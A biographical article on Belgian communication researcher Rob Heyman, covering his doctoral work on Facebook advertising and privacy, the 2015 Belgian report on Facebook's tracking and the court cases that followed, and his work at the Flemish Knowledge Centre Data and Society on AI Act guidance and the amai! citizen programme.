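# Rob Heyman: from research on Facebook and privacy to AI policy in Flanders

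## Education and doctoral research on Facebook advertising, to 2016

Rob Heyman is a Belgian communication researcher at imec-SMIT, a social science research group of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-speaking university. He wrote his doctorate on how Facebook turns personal information into something it can sell, and later became coordinator of the Knowledge Centre Data and Society, a Flemish centre for legal, ethical and social questions about AI and data.

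The name imec-SMIT combines imec, a nanoelectronics research institute that began in Leuven in 1984, with SMIT (Studies on Media, Innovation and Technology), the VUB group. During most of Heyman's doctoral years, SMIT's partner was iMinds, a Flemish research centre for digital technology that was called IBBT until 2012. iMinds had its head office in Ghent and researchers across the Flemish universities, according to Printed Electronics Now's *imec iminds to merge* (2016). Heyman therefore appears in documents of the time under IBBT-SMIT, iMinds-SMIT and imec-SMIT, although he never left the group.

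The merger was mainly imec's idea. According to Focus on Belgium's *iMinds and IMEC join forces* (2016), imec wanted to develop more applied technology in fields such as e-health and needed iMinds' software and design skills to do so. The two centres announced the plan on 19 February 2016 and signed the deed on 21 September. Imec (2016) reported that iMinds then ceased to exist as a legal body and its activities continued inside imec, which now had nearly 3,500 researchers. VUB's research portal lists Heyman as a senior researcher at imec from 1 February 2016, eighteen days before the announcement. The entry presumably uses the later name for a post at iMinds.

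### Studies and the EMSOC project

According to his imec-SMIT staff biography, *Prof. Dr. Rob Heyman*, Heyman took master's degrees in communication sciences and philosophy and completed a doctorate in 2016 on the commodification of personal information in Facebook and how this affected online communication. The biography also lists training as a stakeholder manager at Levuur in 2017.

The doctorate came out of EMSOC (User Empowerment in a Social Media Culture), a project that ran from 2010 to 2014. Communication researchers, lawyers and education researchers from VUB, KU Leuven and Ghent University took part. *How users balance opportunity and risk* (Vanwynsberghe, 2014), another dissertation from the project, records that the Flemish government agency for Innovation by Science and Technology (IWT) funded it. In his lecture slides from December, Heyman (2011) wrote that EMSOC aimed to critically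 examine how far, and by what means, social media increase or reduce their users' power in daily life.

Heyman's part of this was advertising. Academia Europaea's *Jo Pierson* lists two EMSOC reports by Heyman. The first, a 150-page report from January 2011 written with Jo Pierson and Ike Picone, maps how social media commodify personal information. The second, from November 2012 and written with Pierson alone, analyses how businesses build profiles of people. Pierson led SMIT's research unit on data, privacy and empowerment, according to imec-SMIT's *Prof. Dr. Jo Pierson*. He also co-wrote several articles with Heyman between 2011 and 2015.

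Commodification, in this work, means turning what people disclose about themselves into something a company can sell, usually the chance to show an advertisement to a chosen group. *User generated content or user generated audiences*, an EMSOC paper for a conference in Uppsala in May 2012, argues that social media companies have two assets, loyal users and extensive information about them. The companies make money by letting advertisers use the information to reach the users. The paper calls what users contribute "immaterial labour", a term from Italian Marxism for work that produces information, tastes and relationships rather than goods. Somebody who "likes" a band on Facebook is expressing a taste and, on this view, also doing a little unpaid work for whoever sells the band's concert tickets.

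One can doubt that this is labour, since people use Facebook for their own reasons and nobody sets them a task. The paper's empirical findings do not depend on that label. They come from a close analysis of four platforms (Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and StumbleUpon) and expert interviews during 2010. Users consented once, when they registered, to terms that were hard to find and hard to read. The platforms later introduced new kinds of advertising. Some ads were targeted in the ordinary way, some were attached to a friend's name or activity, and some appeared inside the main service, for example in Facebook's News Feed. Users either could not refuse these or did not know there was anything to refuse. The paper concludes that describing social media as "empowering" is incomplete, and that the design of targeted advertising takes power away from users.

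Heyman was teaching similar material by then. His slides from December 2011 discuss StumbleUpon, a service that showed people one web page after another according to their interests, and its "paid discovery" scheme, which included advertisers' pages among the recommendations. He quotes a line saying that, ideally, users would appreciate the advertisement as one of their own finds. The lecture then covers the "filter bubble", Eli Pariser's name for the selection of news and search results that software makes for each person, and Michel Foucault's idea of biopower, a form of power that measures and manages people's lives, whereas older rulers threatened them with death. In the notice for a guest lecture the month before, Heyman (2011) linked these topics by saying that companies sell personal data and also use it to decide what people get to see of the world.

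The second use concerns the other half of the doctorate's subject, the effect on communication. A 2014 conference paper by Heyman and Pierson, listed by Academia Europaea, is about "sponsored stories", the Facebook format that turned a user's actions into advertisements shown to friends. Its title describes the format as an invasion of the "lifeworld", and its subtitle mentions focus groups with Facebook users. A 2015 article by the two in the journal *Social Media + Society* has "Colonization of Lifeworld" in its title. Both titles use the vocabulary of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The lifeworld is the part of society in which people come to an understanding by talking to each other, and the "system" is the part that runs on money and administrative power. Colonisation happens when the system takes over matters that people used to settle by talking. On Facebook, the worry would be that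 a remark to friends starts to function as an advertisement, whatever the person meant by it.

### Two kinds of privacy

In *Evaluating social media privacy settings for personal and advertising purposes*, Heyman, De Wolf and Pierson (2014) distinguish two kinds of privacy that complaints about social networks often confuse. Interpersonal privacy is control over what other users can see about a person. Third-party privacy is control over what companies, including the platform itself and its advertisers, learn about that person.

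To define interpersonal privacy, the three researchers draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a performance in front of an audience. People show different sides of themselves to family, friends and employers, and problems arise when one audience sees what was meant for another. Third-party privacy, which involves no such audience, concerns the data that represent a user when software searches large collections for patterns, so that a company can sort people into groups and sell their attention.

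Suppose an accountant writes on Facebook that she is tired of her job and would like to move to Ghent. She hides the post from her colleagues, so her interpersonal privacy is intact. Facebook can still use the post to place her in a group of people who may soon change jobs or move house. A recruitment agency and a removal firm pay to reach that group, and she sees their advertisements. Neither firm has read the post or needs to know her name. Limiting the post to two close friends would not have changed this, because the setting controls who can read the post, not what the company does with it. Conversely, if she could forbid all use of the post for advertising but left it public, her boss could still read it.

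Heyman, De Wolf and Pierson write that social networks often treat the two kinds of privacy as one, and that researchers sometimes do too. They think this misleads users and confuses the public debate. A user who has sorted her friends into lists, for example, may reasonably feel that her privacy is in order, though she has dealt with only one kind.

The three then applied the distinction to the privacy settings of Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter and presented the result as a flowchart. Users had more options for controlling what reached other users than what reached third parties or the service provider. This comparison interested the researchers because only some settings affect the company's revenue. For example, Facebook might lose revenue when a user removes a post from the data used for advertising, but not when the user hides it from a colleague.

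The finding fits a commercial explanation but doesn't establish one. People need many settings to manage their many audiences, whereas a single switch could in principle keep the one platform from using their data for advertising. Even a designer with no interest in advertising would therefore probably end up with more interpersonal settings. A better test is whether the single switch exists, so the Uppsala paper's finding that users often could not refuse new forms of advertising is stronger evidence than a comparison of how many options there are. Settings also don't show what users want. Heyman, De Wolf and Pierson proposed comparing what people expect in the two situations as the next step.

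### What Belgian marketers said they used

Heyman and Pierson (2014), in *An Explorative Mapping of the Belgian Social Media Marketing Value Network*, examined what third parties do with what they learn about users. They interviewed experts from social media marketing companies and the sector's organisations, and used the answers to map part of the Belgian market as a "value network", a chart of which companies deal with each other and how users' data circulate between them.

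The experts confirmed that they could use many kinds of personal information in a campaign, but said that in practice they used only age, gender, location and language. They gave three main reasons. They said the data were unreliable. The law was also unclear, so they could not judge in advance the risk of using more sensitive details. Finally, they feared that intrusive questions would put off potential customers.

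This usefully corrects the picture of advertisers who know everything about everyone, but two of the three reasons could change. Better data would remove the first, and clearer law, whether stricter or looser, might remove the second. Only the fear of scaring people depends on what the public will put up with. Even that fear concerns questions that customers notice, so it gives marketers no reason to avoid data that a platform has gathered quietly.

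Interviews of this kind are good evidence about marketers' working habits and worries, though people in a criticised trade have some reason to describe themselves as restrained, and the sample covers only part of one small national market. The interviews are much weaker evidence about Facebook. A marketer picks the criteria for a campaign, say Dutch-speaking women between 25 and 34 in Antwerp. The platform then decides which of those women see the advertisement, and it can use everything it has stored about them to do so. The marketer sees the bill and some statistics. A marketer who honestly reports using four kinds of data may therefore have bought a service that used many more. The interviews also can't show what data the platform collects, how long it keeps the data or what it infers.

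In the example of the accountant's post, the study shows something about the removal firm but little about Facebook. Outsiders who wanted to know more about the company had to examine its interface, its technical behaviour or its legal terms. Heyman worked on the terms when he co-wrote *A critical analysis of Facebook's Revised Policies and Terms* (Van Alsenoy, Verdoodt and colleagues, 2015), a report for the Belgian privacy regulator.

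### Writing for the public

In 2013 Heyman, Annet Daems, Dorien Baelden and Pierson edited *hier vloekt men niet, facebook ziet alles*, a Dutch-language book that brought the same research to general readers. Davidsfonds in Leuven published it, and several other researchers contributed chapters. The title means "no swearing here, Facebook sees everything" and plays on a print that used to hang all over Catholic Flanders, including in cafés. The introduction discusses whether social networks are taking the place of the all-seeing eye of providence.

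According to the book's introduction, at least seven in ten people in Flanders used a social network at the time, and 62.9% had a Facebook account. More than half of those with an account on any network said they couldn't go a day without social media. The editors present the book as a guide to using Facebook in an informed way, not as a manifesto against social networks. They acknowledge that these sites offer contact, entertainment and an audience for people who never had one.

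In his own chapter, Heyman argues that Facebook is free because users provide personal data in exchange, which the company uses to build profiles and sell personalised advertising. Commercial motives had become more important since Facebook's stock market flotation in 2012. He also describes how Facebook filters what people see based on their profiles. His most distinctive claim is that small, easily overlooked changes in settings and terms of use add up to give the company ever more control over personal data and over what people produce, select and spread on the site.

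Ralf De Wolf's chapter deals with interpersonal privacy, for example when a teenager's school and friends read the same page. Other chapters cover surveillance by governments and police, the risks to children, and a decision tree that directs worried users to the right organisation. There is some tension between the book's purpose and its findings, because teaching people to manage their settings helps with interpersonal privacy, where settings exist, but much less with the company's own use of data. The EMSOC researchers repeatedly found that users had little or no choice about that use. The editors seem to have been aware of this, since the book also covers what governments and the industry should do, and De Wolf ends his chapter by asking whether user control will be enough in future.

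VUB's research portal lists two press items from 13 January 2016 under Heyman's name. One is titled "Geef toe, uw privacy kan u gestolen worden" (roughly, "Admit it, you couldn't care less about your privacy"). The other has the same words after the heading "Essay: why you throw your private life up for grabs". The portal classes both as expert comment without naming the outlet or the essay's writer, so a journalist may well have written the provocative title.

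Heyman discussed Facebook and new media in a short, undated profile by VUB. The profile most likely dates from 2016, because it describes him as already holding the doctorate and working at iMinds-SMIT, a name that *Platforms, privacy and dis/empowerment by design* (Pierson, 2016) still used in May of that year. Heyman told the university that Facebook has "a hidden power, that we all just take for granted". He liked to challenge this by pointing out that things had been different only six months earlier. It struck him that nobody ever asked for new media to turn in another direction. He said that corporations announce the future and people give up more of their rights and become more dependent, until it becomes "almost unthinkable to imagine another future".

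## The 2015 report on Facebook's terms and the turn to data protection practice

In late 2014 Facebook announced new terms of service and a new data use policy, which would apply from 30 January 2015. The data protection authorities of the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany led a European task force to examine them. According to Lexgo's *Belgian research report claims Facebook tracks the internet use of everyone*, Bart Tommelein, the Belgian state secretary for privacy, also urged the national regulator, the Privacy Commission, to investigate. The Commission turned to researchers in Leuven and Brussels, who wrote *From social media service to advertising network* for it (Van Alsenoy, Verdoodt and colleagues, 2015). Heyman is the third of six authors.

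The authors came from three groups that were then part of iMinds: a centre for law and information technology at KU Leuven, the computer security group COSIC, also at KU Leuven, and SMIT. Pierson was one of seven academics who supervised the work, which built on EMSOC and on SPION, another Flemish research project.

The first public version appeared on 23 February 2015. A second, on 31 March, revised the chapters on privacy settings, contract terms and tracking. According to AdExchanger's *Facebook Bites Back At Updated EU Privacy Report*, the main news in the second version was that Facebook put cookies (small files that a website stores in a browser and can read again later) on the browsers of everyone who visited its site, including people without an account and people who had opted out of tracking. The version of 25 August, still marked "draft" on its cover, revised the chapters on settings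 and contract terms again, along with those on location, combining data and users' legal rights.

### What the researchers found

Under the Data Protection Directive, the EU law then in force, a company needed a legal ground for each use of personal data. Facebook's contract with a user covered uses that were necessary for the service, such as creating a profile. The company's legitimate interests might cover a few others, such as keeping the system secure. Van Alsenoy and colleagues argued that targeted advertising fell under neither ground, so Facebook needed consent that was free, specific, informed and unambiguous.

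Facebook treated a click on "Sign Up" as agreement to all its terms. Users could not join for the basic functions and refuse commercial profiling, and people who stayed away missed out on a site their friends used. The policy named purposes as broad as improving and developing services. The researchers called it "highly questionable" whether such consent was valid. They had reason to be cautious, because the directive did not expressly require consent for targeted advertising. They inferred the requirement from what they considered a normal reading of the law, and a lawyer who counted advertising among a company's legitimate interests would have rejected that inference.

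The researchers' criticism of the default settings was better supported. A user's sexual preference and list of friends were public by default. An app could collect many kinds of information about the friends of anyone who installed it, even if those friends had never heard of it. Facebook also used people's activity on other websites to target advertisements unless they opted out, which took six steps and a visit to an advertising industry body's website. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national privacy regulators, had already said that doing nothing does not count as consent to this kind of advertising. The researchers concluded that Facebook's opt-out system didn't meet the legal standard.

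They also described a "false sense of control". Facebook assured people in its tutorial that they were in charge, but the tutorial covered only the settings for other users. The legal complaint now included the distinction between interpersonal and third-party privacy from Heyman's doctoral years.

The chapter on combining and sharing data explains how the advertising worked. With Custom Audiences, an advertiser uploaded its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, and Facebook matched them with its accounts. With Lookalike Audiences, Facebook worked out what those customers had in common and found a larger group of users who resembled them. The removal firm in the earlier example would only have had to upload its past customers' contact details. Facebook could then have found people like the accountant without the firm learning which traits she shared with its customers. Atlas, an advertising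 platform that Facebook bought in 2013, extended this kind of targeting to other websites and could connect advertisements with purchases that people later made by phone.

The directive allowed companies to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Facebook's policy contained specific provisions, but the company also gave itself permission to use "all of the information we have" to provide its services and choose advertisements. The researchers argued that such catch-all clauses removed most of the value of the specific ones. They mainly assessed how clearly Facebook explained its practices rather than whether the practices were acceptable, but they did say that any combining or sharing of data for advertising required users to opt in.

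Facebook tracked people on other websites through social plug-ins, such as the Like button on a newspaper's site. When a reader opened an article with such a button, the browser sent Facebook the article's address and any Facebook cookies it already held, even if the reader didn't click the button. More than 13 million sites had one at the time, including health and government sites. A cookie named "datr" contained a number unique to the browser and lasted two years. Facebook set it when somebody opened any page on facebook.com, such as the page of a local event, even if they had no account.

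Article 5(3) of the EU's e-Privacy Directive requires consent before a company stores or reads a cookie. It exempts cookies that are strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested, and those used for the technical transmission of a message. Logged-in members have arguably requested working Like buttons, but people without an account have not. The researchers therefore concluded that tracking non-users broke the law even if Facebook never used the data for advertising.

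They also tested the opt-out that Facebook recommended to Europeans. When they used the opt-out site in a browser with no Facebook cookies, Facebook set the datr cookie. Opting out could therefore cause Facebook to start tracking people it had not been tracking. Facebook did not set the cookie on the opt-out sites for American and Canadian users. This test is the report's best evidence because other people could repeat it and the result did not depend on how they interpreted a privacy policy.

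The Irish Data Protection Commissioner had examined the same plug-ins in 2011 and was less worried, as long as Facebook kept little data for a short time and did not use it for profiling. Facebook promised at the time to delete the data within 90 days. But in 2014 it announced that it would use people's browsing for advertising, and its 2015 policy did not include the 90-day limit. The Irish assessment therefore supported Facebook's position less than it had in 2011. The researchers also objected to Facebook giving itself permission to use fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its combination of characteristics and needs no cookie, but they had no technical evidence that Facebook used it for profiling.

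The researchers also assessed Facebook's contract terms under consumer law. Facebook limited its liability to 100 dollars or what the user had paid it in the past year, whichever was greater, but users had to cover all of Facebook's losses and legal costs from any claim related to what they did or posted. A user in Ghent who wanted to sue had to do so in California. EU law treats a standard clause as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, and separate rules let consumers sue in their own country. The researchers concluded that several clauses were unlawful, as they had been in 2013. A Berlin court had already struck down some of them in 2012, including Facebook's right to change the terms on its own and its very broad licence to use people's photos and videos.

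### Heyman's part in the report

The report does not credit any chapter to an individual author, so none of these findings can safely be attributed to Heyman. He is not one of the five signatories of the technical annex on tracking.

The part closest to Heyman's own research concerns sponsored stories, the subject of a 2014 conference paper he wrote with Pierson. Van Alsenoy and colleagues give the example of somebody who criticised an advertisement for a dubious fitness programme and whose friends then saw what looked like an endorsement. Users couldn't view their own sponsored stories and could only avoid appearing in them by no longer "liking" things. Heyman may well have contributed to this part, but the overlap in subject doesn't establish that he wrote it.

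SMIT contributed the kind of research it had done in the EMSOC studies, which described the choices users had and the ones they lacked. The lawyers added a standard by which a missing choice could count as a breach. This made a practical difference to the Privacy Commission, because a regulator can act on a finding that a company lacks valid consent but can do little with a finding that a design takes power away from users.

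### Facebook's reply and the court cases

Richard Allan, Facebook's vice-president of policy for Europe, responded on 8 April 2015 in *Setting the Record Straight on a Belgian Academic Report*. He wrote that the company was open about its cookies and that the researchers had misleadingly used the word "tracking" for ordinary records of website visits. He also said that if people opted out, Facebook stopped using their activity elsewhere to target advertisements, on all their devices. He conceded that the researchers had found a bug through which Facebook might have set cookies in the browsers of people who were visiting other websites, and said the company was fixing it.

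Much of this reply concerned what Facebook did with the data, whereas the researchers' main objection was that Facebook stored and read the cookies at all without consent. Article 5(3) applies as soon as cookies are stored or read, so a promise not to use the data for advertising does not address the objection. The bug explained only the cookies set on a few outside websites, not the datr cookie that people without an account received when they opened a page on facebook.com.

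Allan also disputed the claim that users couldn't opt out of "social ads", which show a user's name and "like" beside an advertisement. The researchers had written that users could, as TNW's *Facebook hits back at study claiming it had breached EU privacy law* pointed out, but that no opt-out existed for sponsored stories. Allan was at least partly right on another point when he wrote that apps no longer received a person's whole list of friends. The August draft quotes this statement, but adds that Facebook's settings page and data policy still described the old practice.

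By May 2015 the Privacy Commission had found Facebook's way of obtaining consent inadequate, according to *Why EU authorities are taking a closer look at Facebook's privacy practices* (2015), an LSE Media Policy Project blog post by two of the report's co-authors. The Commission could not impose fines but, according to the post, it could go to court. It did so that year over the cookies and plug-ins.

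In November 2015 the Commission won an interim order against the tracking of non-users, with a penalty of €250,000 for each day Facebook failed to comply. Facebook maintained that the datr cookie protected its service against attacks. It said it could comply safely only by blocking non-users in Belgium from its pages, which it then did, as Silicon UK's *Belgian Appeal Strikes Down Facebook Privacy Ruling* reported.

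The Brussels Court of Appeal overturned the order in June 2016. CIO's *Facebook wins appeal over tracking non-members in Belgium* gives two reasons, neither of which concerns whether the tracking was lawful. First, a court can make such an order only in urgent cases, and the Commission had waited until 2015 to act against a practice Facebook began in 2012. Second, the judges held that Belgian courts had no jurisdiction over Facebook Ireland, which dealt with European users, or over its American parent.

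In the main case, the Dutch-speaking Court of First Instance in Brussels ruled for the Commission on 16 February 2018, and Facebook appealed. Three months later the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the old directive, and the Commission became the Belgian Data Protection Authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment takes the lead. For Facebook this was the Irish regulator, so it became doubtful whether the Belgian authority could continue the case.

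In May 2019 the Court of Appeal put that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It also found again that it had no jurisdiction over the Irish and American companies. GAVC Law's blog post *Brussels Court of Appeal rejects jurisdiction against Facebook Inc Facebook Ireland* (2019) supports the judges' decision and notes that the Belgian authority's press release did not mention this defeat.

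The European court ruled on 15 June 2021. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Facebook case* (2021), the judgment allows a national authority that isn't the lead authority to bring a case before its own courts under certain conditions. Such an authority may also continue a case about events before the GDPR, if the other conditions are met. The Belgian authority welcomed the ruling but still had to work out whether its own case, then before the Brussels Court of Appeal, met the conditions. Six years of litigation had settled a good deal about who could take Facebook to court and where, but the appeal judges had not yet decided whether the tracking was legal.

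### From platforms to organisations

Heyman became a senior researcher at imec in February 2016. The following year he trained as a stakeholder manager at Levuur, a Belgian consultancy that helps organisations involve the public and other interested parties in their decisions. The training fits the aim he describes in his imec-SMIT biography, which is to uncover how data lead to personalised decisions and help people understand this. He finds it odd that data remain so poorly understood when there is so much talk of "big data".

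He lists his methods as privacy impact assessments, data mapping surveys, privacy literacy surveys and co-creation sessions. Suppose a town wants an app for residents to report loose paving stones. Data mapping would trace a resident's photo and location from the phone to the town hall, the road crew and the software supplier. A literacy survey would ask residents what they think happens to this information. The impact assessment would identify risks, such as the supplier keeping everyone's locations for years, and ways to reduce them before the app launches. In a co-creation session, residents, officials and the supplier would compare the data map with their expectations and adjust the design together.

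The mapping resembles the chart of companies and data flows that Heyman and Pierson drew for Belgian marketing. The 2015 team studied Facebook from outside and could publish whatever it found. An adviser can instead ask the town's staff where the data go and change a system before it does harm, but depends on their cooperation and perhaps on their willingness to hear bad news. Demand for this work probably grew in these years, because from May 2018 the GDPR required impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data.

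The earliest project listed on Heyman's profile on VUB's research portal began in January 2024, so the profile includes no example of how he applied these methods between 2016 and 2019.

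## Coordinating the Knowledge Centre Data and Society

The Flemish government set up the Knowledge Centre Data and Society (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) on the VUB campus in 2019 as part of the Flemish AI plan. Heyman came to coordinate the centre.

### Why Flanders set up the centre

The plan provides 12 million euros for research, 15 million for the use of AI in companies and 5 million for supporting activities, according to KU Leuven's lecture slides *Hasselts Leesgezelschap AI 21 11 2023* (2023). The 5 million has to cover training and public outreach as well as law and ethics, so the centre gets only part of the smallest budget.

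According to the OECD, the money for companies goes through existing subsidy schemes. The government reserved funds for AI proposals but added no criteria for judging them. A company could therefore apparently get a subsidy for an AI project without contacting the centre, whose advice is voluntary.

Hilde Crevits, the Flemish minister for innovation, opened the centre, most likely in the last three months of 2019. She had taken office that October, and the OECD's *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025) gives 2019 as the starting year. Computable, an IT trade publication, reported her reasons. She said that science and technology drive social progress but also require thorough ethical reflection. She expected this to increase public support for digitalisation and AI, and she thought ethical frameworks could set Flanders, Belgium and Europe apart from the world's great powers.

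Ethical reflection and public support can conflict, since careful reflection on an AI system may lead people to conclude that nobody should use it. Heyman's research on Facebook had mostly been critical. The centre has allowed for some doubt about AI, at least in its events. VUB's programme for one of them included a session on whether everyone should embrace AI and another on how Belgium should organise AI supervision.

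Three university groups run the centre: imec-SMIT at VUB, the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) at KU Leuven, and imec-MICT, a media and communication research group at Ghent University. In an event biography, VUB describes Wannes Ooms of CiTiP as explaining regulation to people who work with AI and helping to develop legal guidelines. SMIT staff work on ethics in practice and on involving employees when a company introduces new technology. Lawyers from Leuven and communication researchers from SMIT also worked together on the 2015 Facebook report. The OECD and VUB list the Ghent group as a partner without specifying its task.

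The Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation funds the centre, which is meant to serve companies, policymakers, regulators and citizens. A small team can't advise all of them individually. According to VUB's *Knowledge Center Data & Society*, the centre therefore planned to work through umbrella organisations, giving them guidelines and training their trainers so that the knowledge would reach their members. In *Vacature jobstudent*, a 2026 job advertisement, the centre described its target groups more narrowly as business and policymakers, but it also mentioned support for civil society and citizens, whom it reaches largely through the amai! programme.

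### Who coordinates it

It is not clear when Heyman became coordinator. *Rob Heyman*, an undated profile by the Brussels AI institute FARI, calls him "a coordinator" of the centre. The profile can hardly be older than 2021, since FARI celebrated its fifth anniversary in 2026. An undated VUB event page calls him coordinator and his colleague Pieter Duysburgh co-coordinator. One speaker's biography on that page refers to the "upcoming" AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024, so Heyman had probably taken up the role by 2024. He may have held it since the centre opened, but neither page establishes this.

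Duysburgh has had several titles. imec-SMIT's undated biography, *Pieter Duysburgh*, describes him as the centre's "operational lead", who manages it and works on several of its projects. *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026*, which the centre published on 2 December 2026, lists him as "Coördinator".

Heyman's exact title at the centre in December 2026 is uncertain, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that Duysburgh had replaced him. The two men had already shared the role, and a website may well shorten "co-coordinator" to "coordinator". Heyman's imec-SMIT biography omits the title, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't mention the centre either. VUB's research portal still lists him as a senior researcher at imec and as the person responsible for the current edition of amai!, one of the centre's main programmes.

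Heyman's role is also harder to describe than Duysburgh's. If Duysburgh handles daily management, Heyman presumably focuses more on research direction and projects. FARI says his research looks for ways to involve lawyers, civil society and users while a technology is still being developed, so that their values influence the design. He had used co-creation sessions for a similar purpose in his data protection work.

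### From the AI Act to a to-do list

The centre's tools are free, and many turn a legal text into a series of questions. For example, *Tool: AI Act transparantievereisten* presents a 2026 guide by Sabra Ibnouthen and Sultan Erdogan to the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. The guide has three checkpoints. To see how they work, suppose the town from the earlier example now wants residents to report loose paving stones to a chatbot.

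At the first checkpoint, the town finds out whether the AI Act covers the system. The centre offers a separate six-step tool for this. A chatbot built on a language model falls under the Act, but an online form with a fixed list of street names and defects would not.

The second checkpoint concerns the town's role and the duties that come with it. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use a system in their work. If the town subscribes to a software firm's chatbot, the firm is the provider and the town is the deployer. But if the town pays the firm to build a chatbot and launches it under the town's own name, the town becomes the provider. This would probably surprise some officials, because the firm does the programming in both cases.

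For each duty, the user then works out whether it applies, whether there is an exception, and what to do. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A chatbot called "Stefan" that chats about the weather probably doesn't qualify for the exception, so the town, as provider, needs a notice. The town must also consider a separate duty to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Ibnouthen and Erdogan advise users to assess each duty separately because one system can give rise to several.

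The town may also have duties as a deployer. For example, if its communications officer uses AI to generate a picture of the market square with new paving, and residents could mistake it for a real photograph, the town must disclose that the picture is artificial. Article 50 also requires disclosure for AI-written texts that inform the public about matters of public interest, such as an announcement about the roadworks, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

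The last checkpoint covers how the town gives the information. The notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and visible no later than the first contact. A sentence deep in the terms of use, which was roughly how Facebook informed its users in 2015, would not be enough. The town ends up with four tasks: putting a notice above the chat window, having the supplier mark the chatbot's text, labelling the picture, and recording who approved the announcement.

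A guide like this is most useful for ordinary cases. Users still have to judge whether residents would mistake a particular picture for a photograph, and nobody checks their answers. The licence lets anyone share the guide for non-commercial purposes, but distributing an adapted version requires permission. A federation of municipalities, for example, would need permission to send its members a version with its own examples, although the centre had hoped to reach people through such organisations.

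### New deadlines in 2026

Guides to a law also become outdated when the law changes. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, including an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. After its adoption the centre published a new timeline on 26 August 2026, *brAInfood - Tijdlijn AI Act*. Together with the guides on transparency and AI literacy, it gives these dates:

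| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty concerning staff's AI literacy, which the Omnibus later relaxed |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the transition period for certain systems already on the market; ban on AI systems that can produce intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
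| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

The ban covers systems designed to make such material. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, when the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent this.

The high-risk rules for Annex III were originally due in August 2026, so organisations gained sixteen months, which they may need. Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt* that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority urged certain organisations to start preparing for the test they must carry out before using a high-risk system from December 2027. The transparency rules took effect on schedule. The Commission began enforcing them on 2 August, according to Monterie (2026) in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*.

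The Omnibus also changed what organisations must do about AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The old Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but do not have to reach any particular level. The centre explains in *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen* (2026) that this is an obligation to make an effort, and that Article 4 does not require employers to test their staff. The people who oversee a high-risk system must still be competent to do so.

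A town that trained its officials in 2025 has therefore lost nothing, but one that did little has less to fear. This is awkward for the centre, which encourages training, because the legal duty was one of its better arguments. At the Flanders AI Forum in Mechelen on 20 October 2026, its staff gave companies other reasons to train employees. In a session with VAIA, the Flemish AI academy, they argued that AI only really works in a company when all the staff are involved, and that different jobs require different training. In another session, they presented free tools for collecting employees' ideas about AI and finding blind spots in its use. In a third, they offered a checklist of first steps under the AI Act that companies could take whatever happened to the remaining deadlines.

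### AI in the Flemish administration

The centre also advises the government that funds it. It worked with UNESCO's AI ethics team and the AI expertise centre of Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's digital agency, to develop a shared vision of how the Flemish administration should govern its own use of AI. It published the main findings on 23 October 2026 in *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* ("Give your AI principles a backbone"). The European Commission paid for the research through its Technical Support Instrument, which helps member states with reforms. The work is part of a larger UNESCO project that, according to the OECD's *AI-Ready Flemish Public Administration* (2025), assesses how well prepared the administration is and helps it apply new digital laws quickly.

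The researchers interviewed experts and held three workshops. The administration already had principles, for example that AI should be democratic, trustworthy and centred on people. The researchers wanted an organisation to support these principles. An official who suspects that a system for ranking job applicants discriminates needs to know whom to tell, who can suspend the system, and how to find out whether the problem has gone away. The vision therefore calls for guidelines, procedures, assigned responsibilities and monitoring. Its six points also include building local arrangements on a common foundation, matching the amount of governance to the case, and continuing the work after a system's launch.

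This is sensible advice, though a vision has no legal force and its effect will depend on whether departments assign people and money to it. The Flemish education minister, Zuhal Demir, has promised schools safe pathways and clear safety rules so that they won't each have to assess the legal, technical and ethical risks, according to Belga's *Flemish universities to develop AI framework for education*. Most of the centre's tools, by comparison, help organisations make such assessments themselves.

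### amai!

Heyman's clearest current responsibility is amai!, a programme that informs citizens about AI and involves them in developing it. The name is a Flemish exclamation meaning roughly "oh my!". The centre runs the programme with Scivil, the Flemish knowledge centre for citizen science. VUB's research portal lists Heyman as the promoter (the Belgian term for the academic responsible for a university project) of the sixth edition, which runs from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027.

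Each cycle starts with citizens' ideas and problems. Citizens and experts then work out together what the problem is and whether AI could help. In an open call, groups of researchers, companies, public bodies and civil society organisations propose projects based on the ideas. According to *From Idea to Impact* (Duerinckx, Bers and colleagues, 2026), the selection combines expert review, a public vote and citizen juries. The criteria are a project's value to society, its innovation in AI and the degree of citizen participation. In the final phase, the winners carry out their projects with citizens involved.

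Citizens thus have a say in which projects get money, which is more than most consultations offer, but the programme is based on the assumption that AI is worth developing. VUB's description of the fourth edition gives the general aim as increasing public support for AI in Flanders, and Crevits had expressed a similar hope at the centre's opening. A resident might reasonably think a new pedestrian crossing is the best solution to a traffic problem, but a call for AI projects can't fund one.

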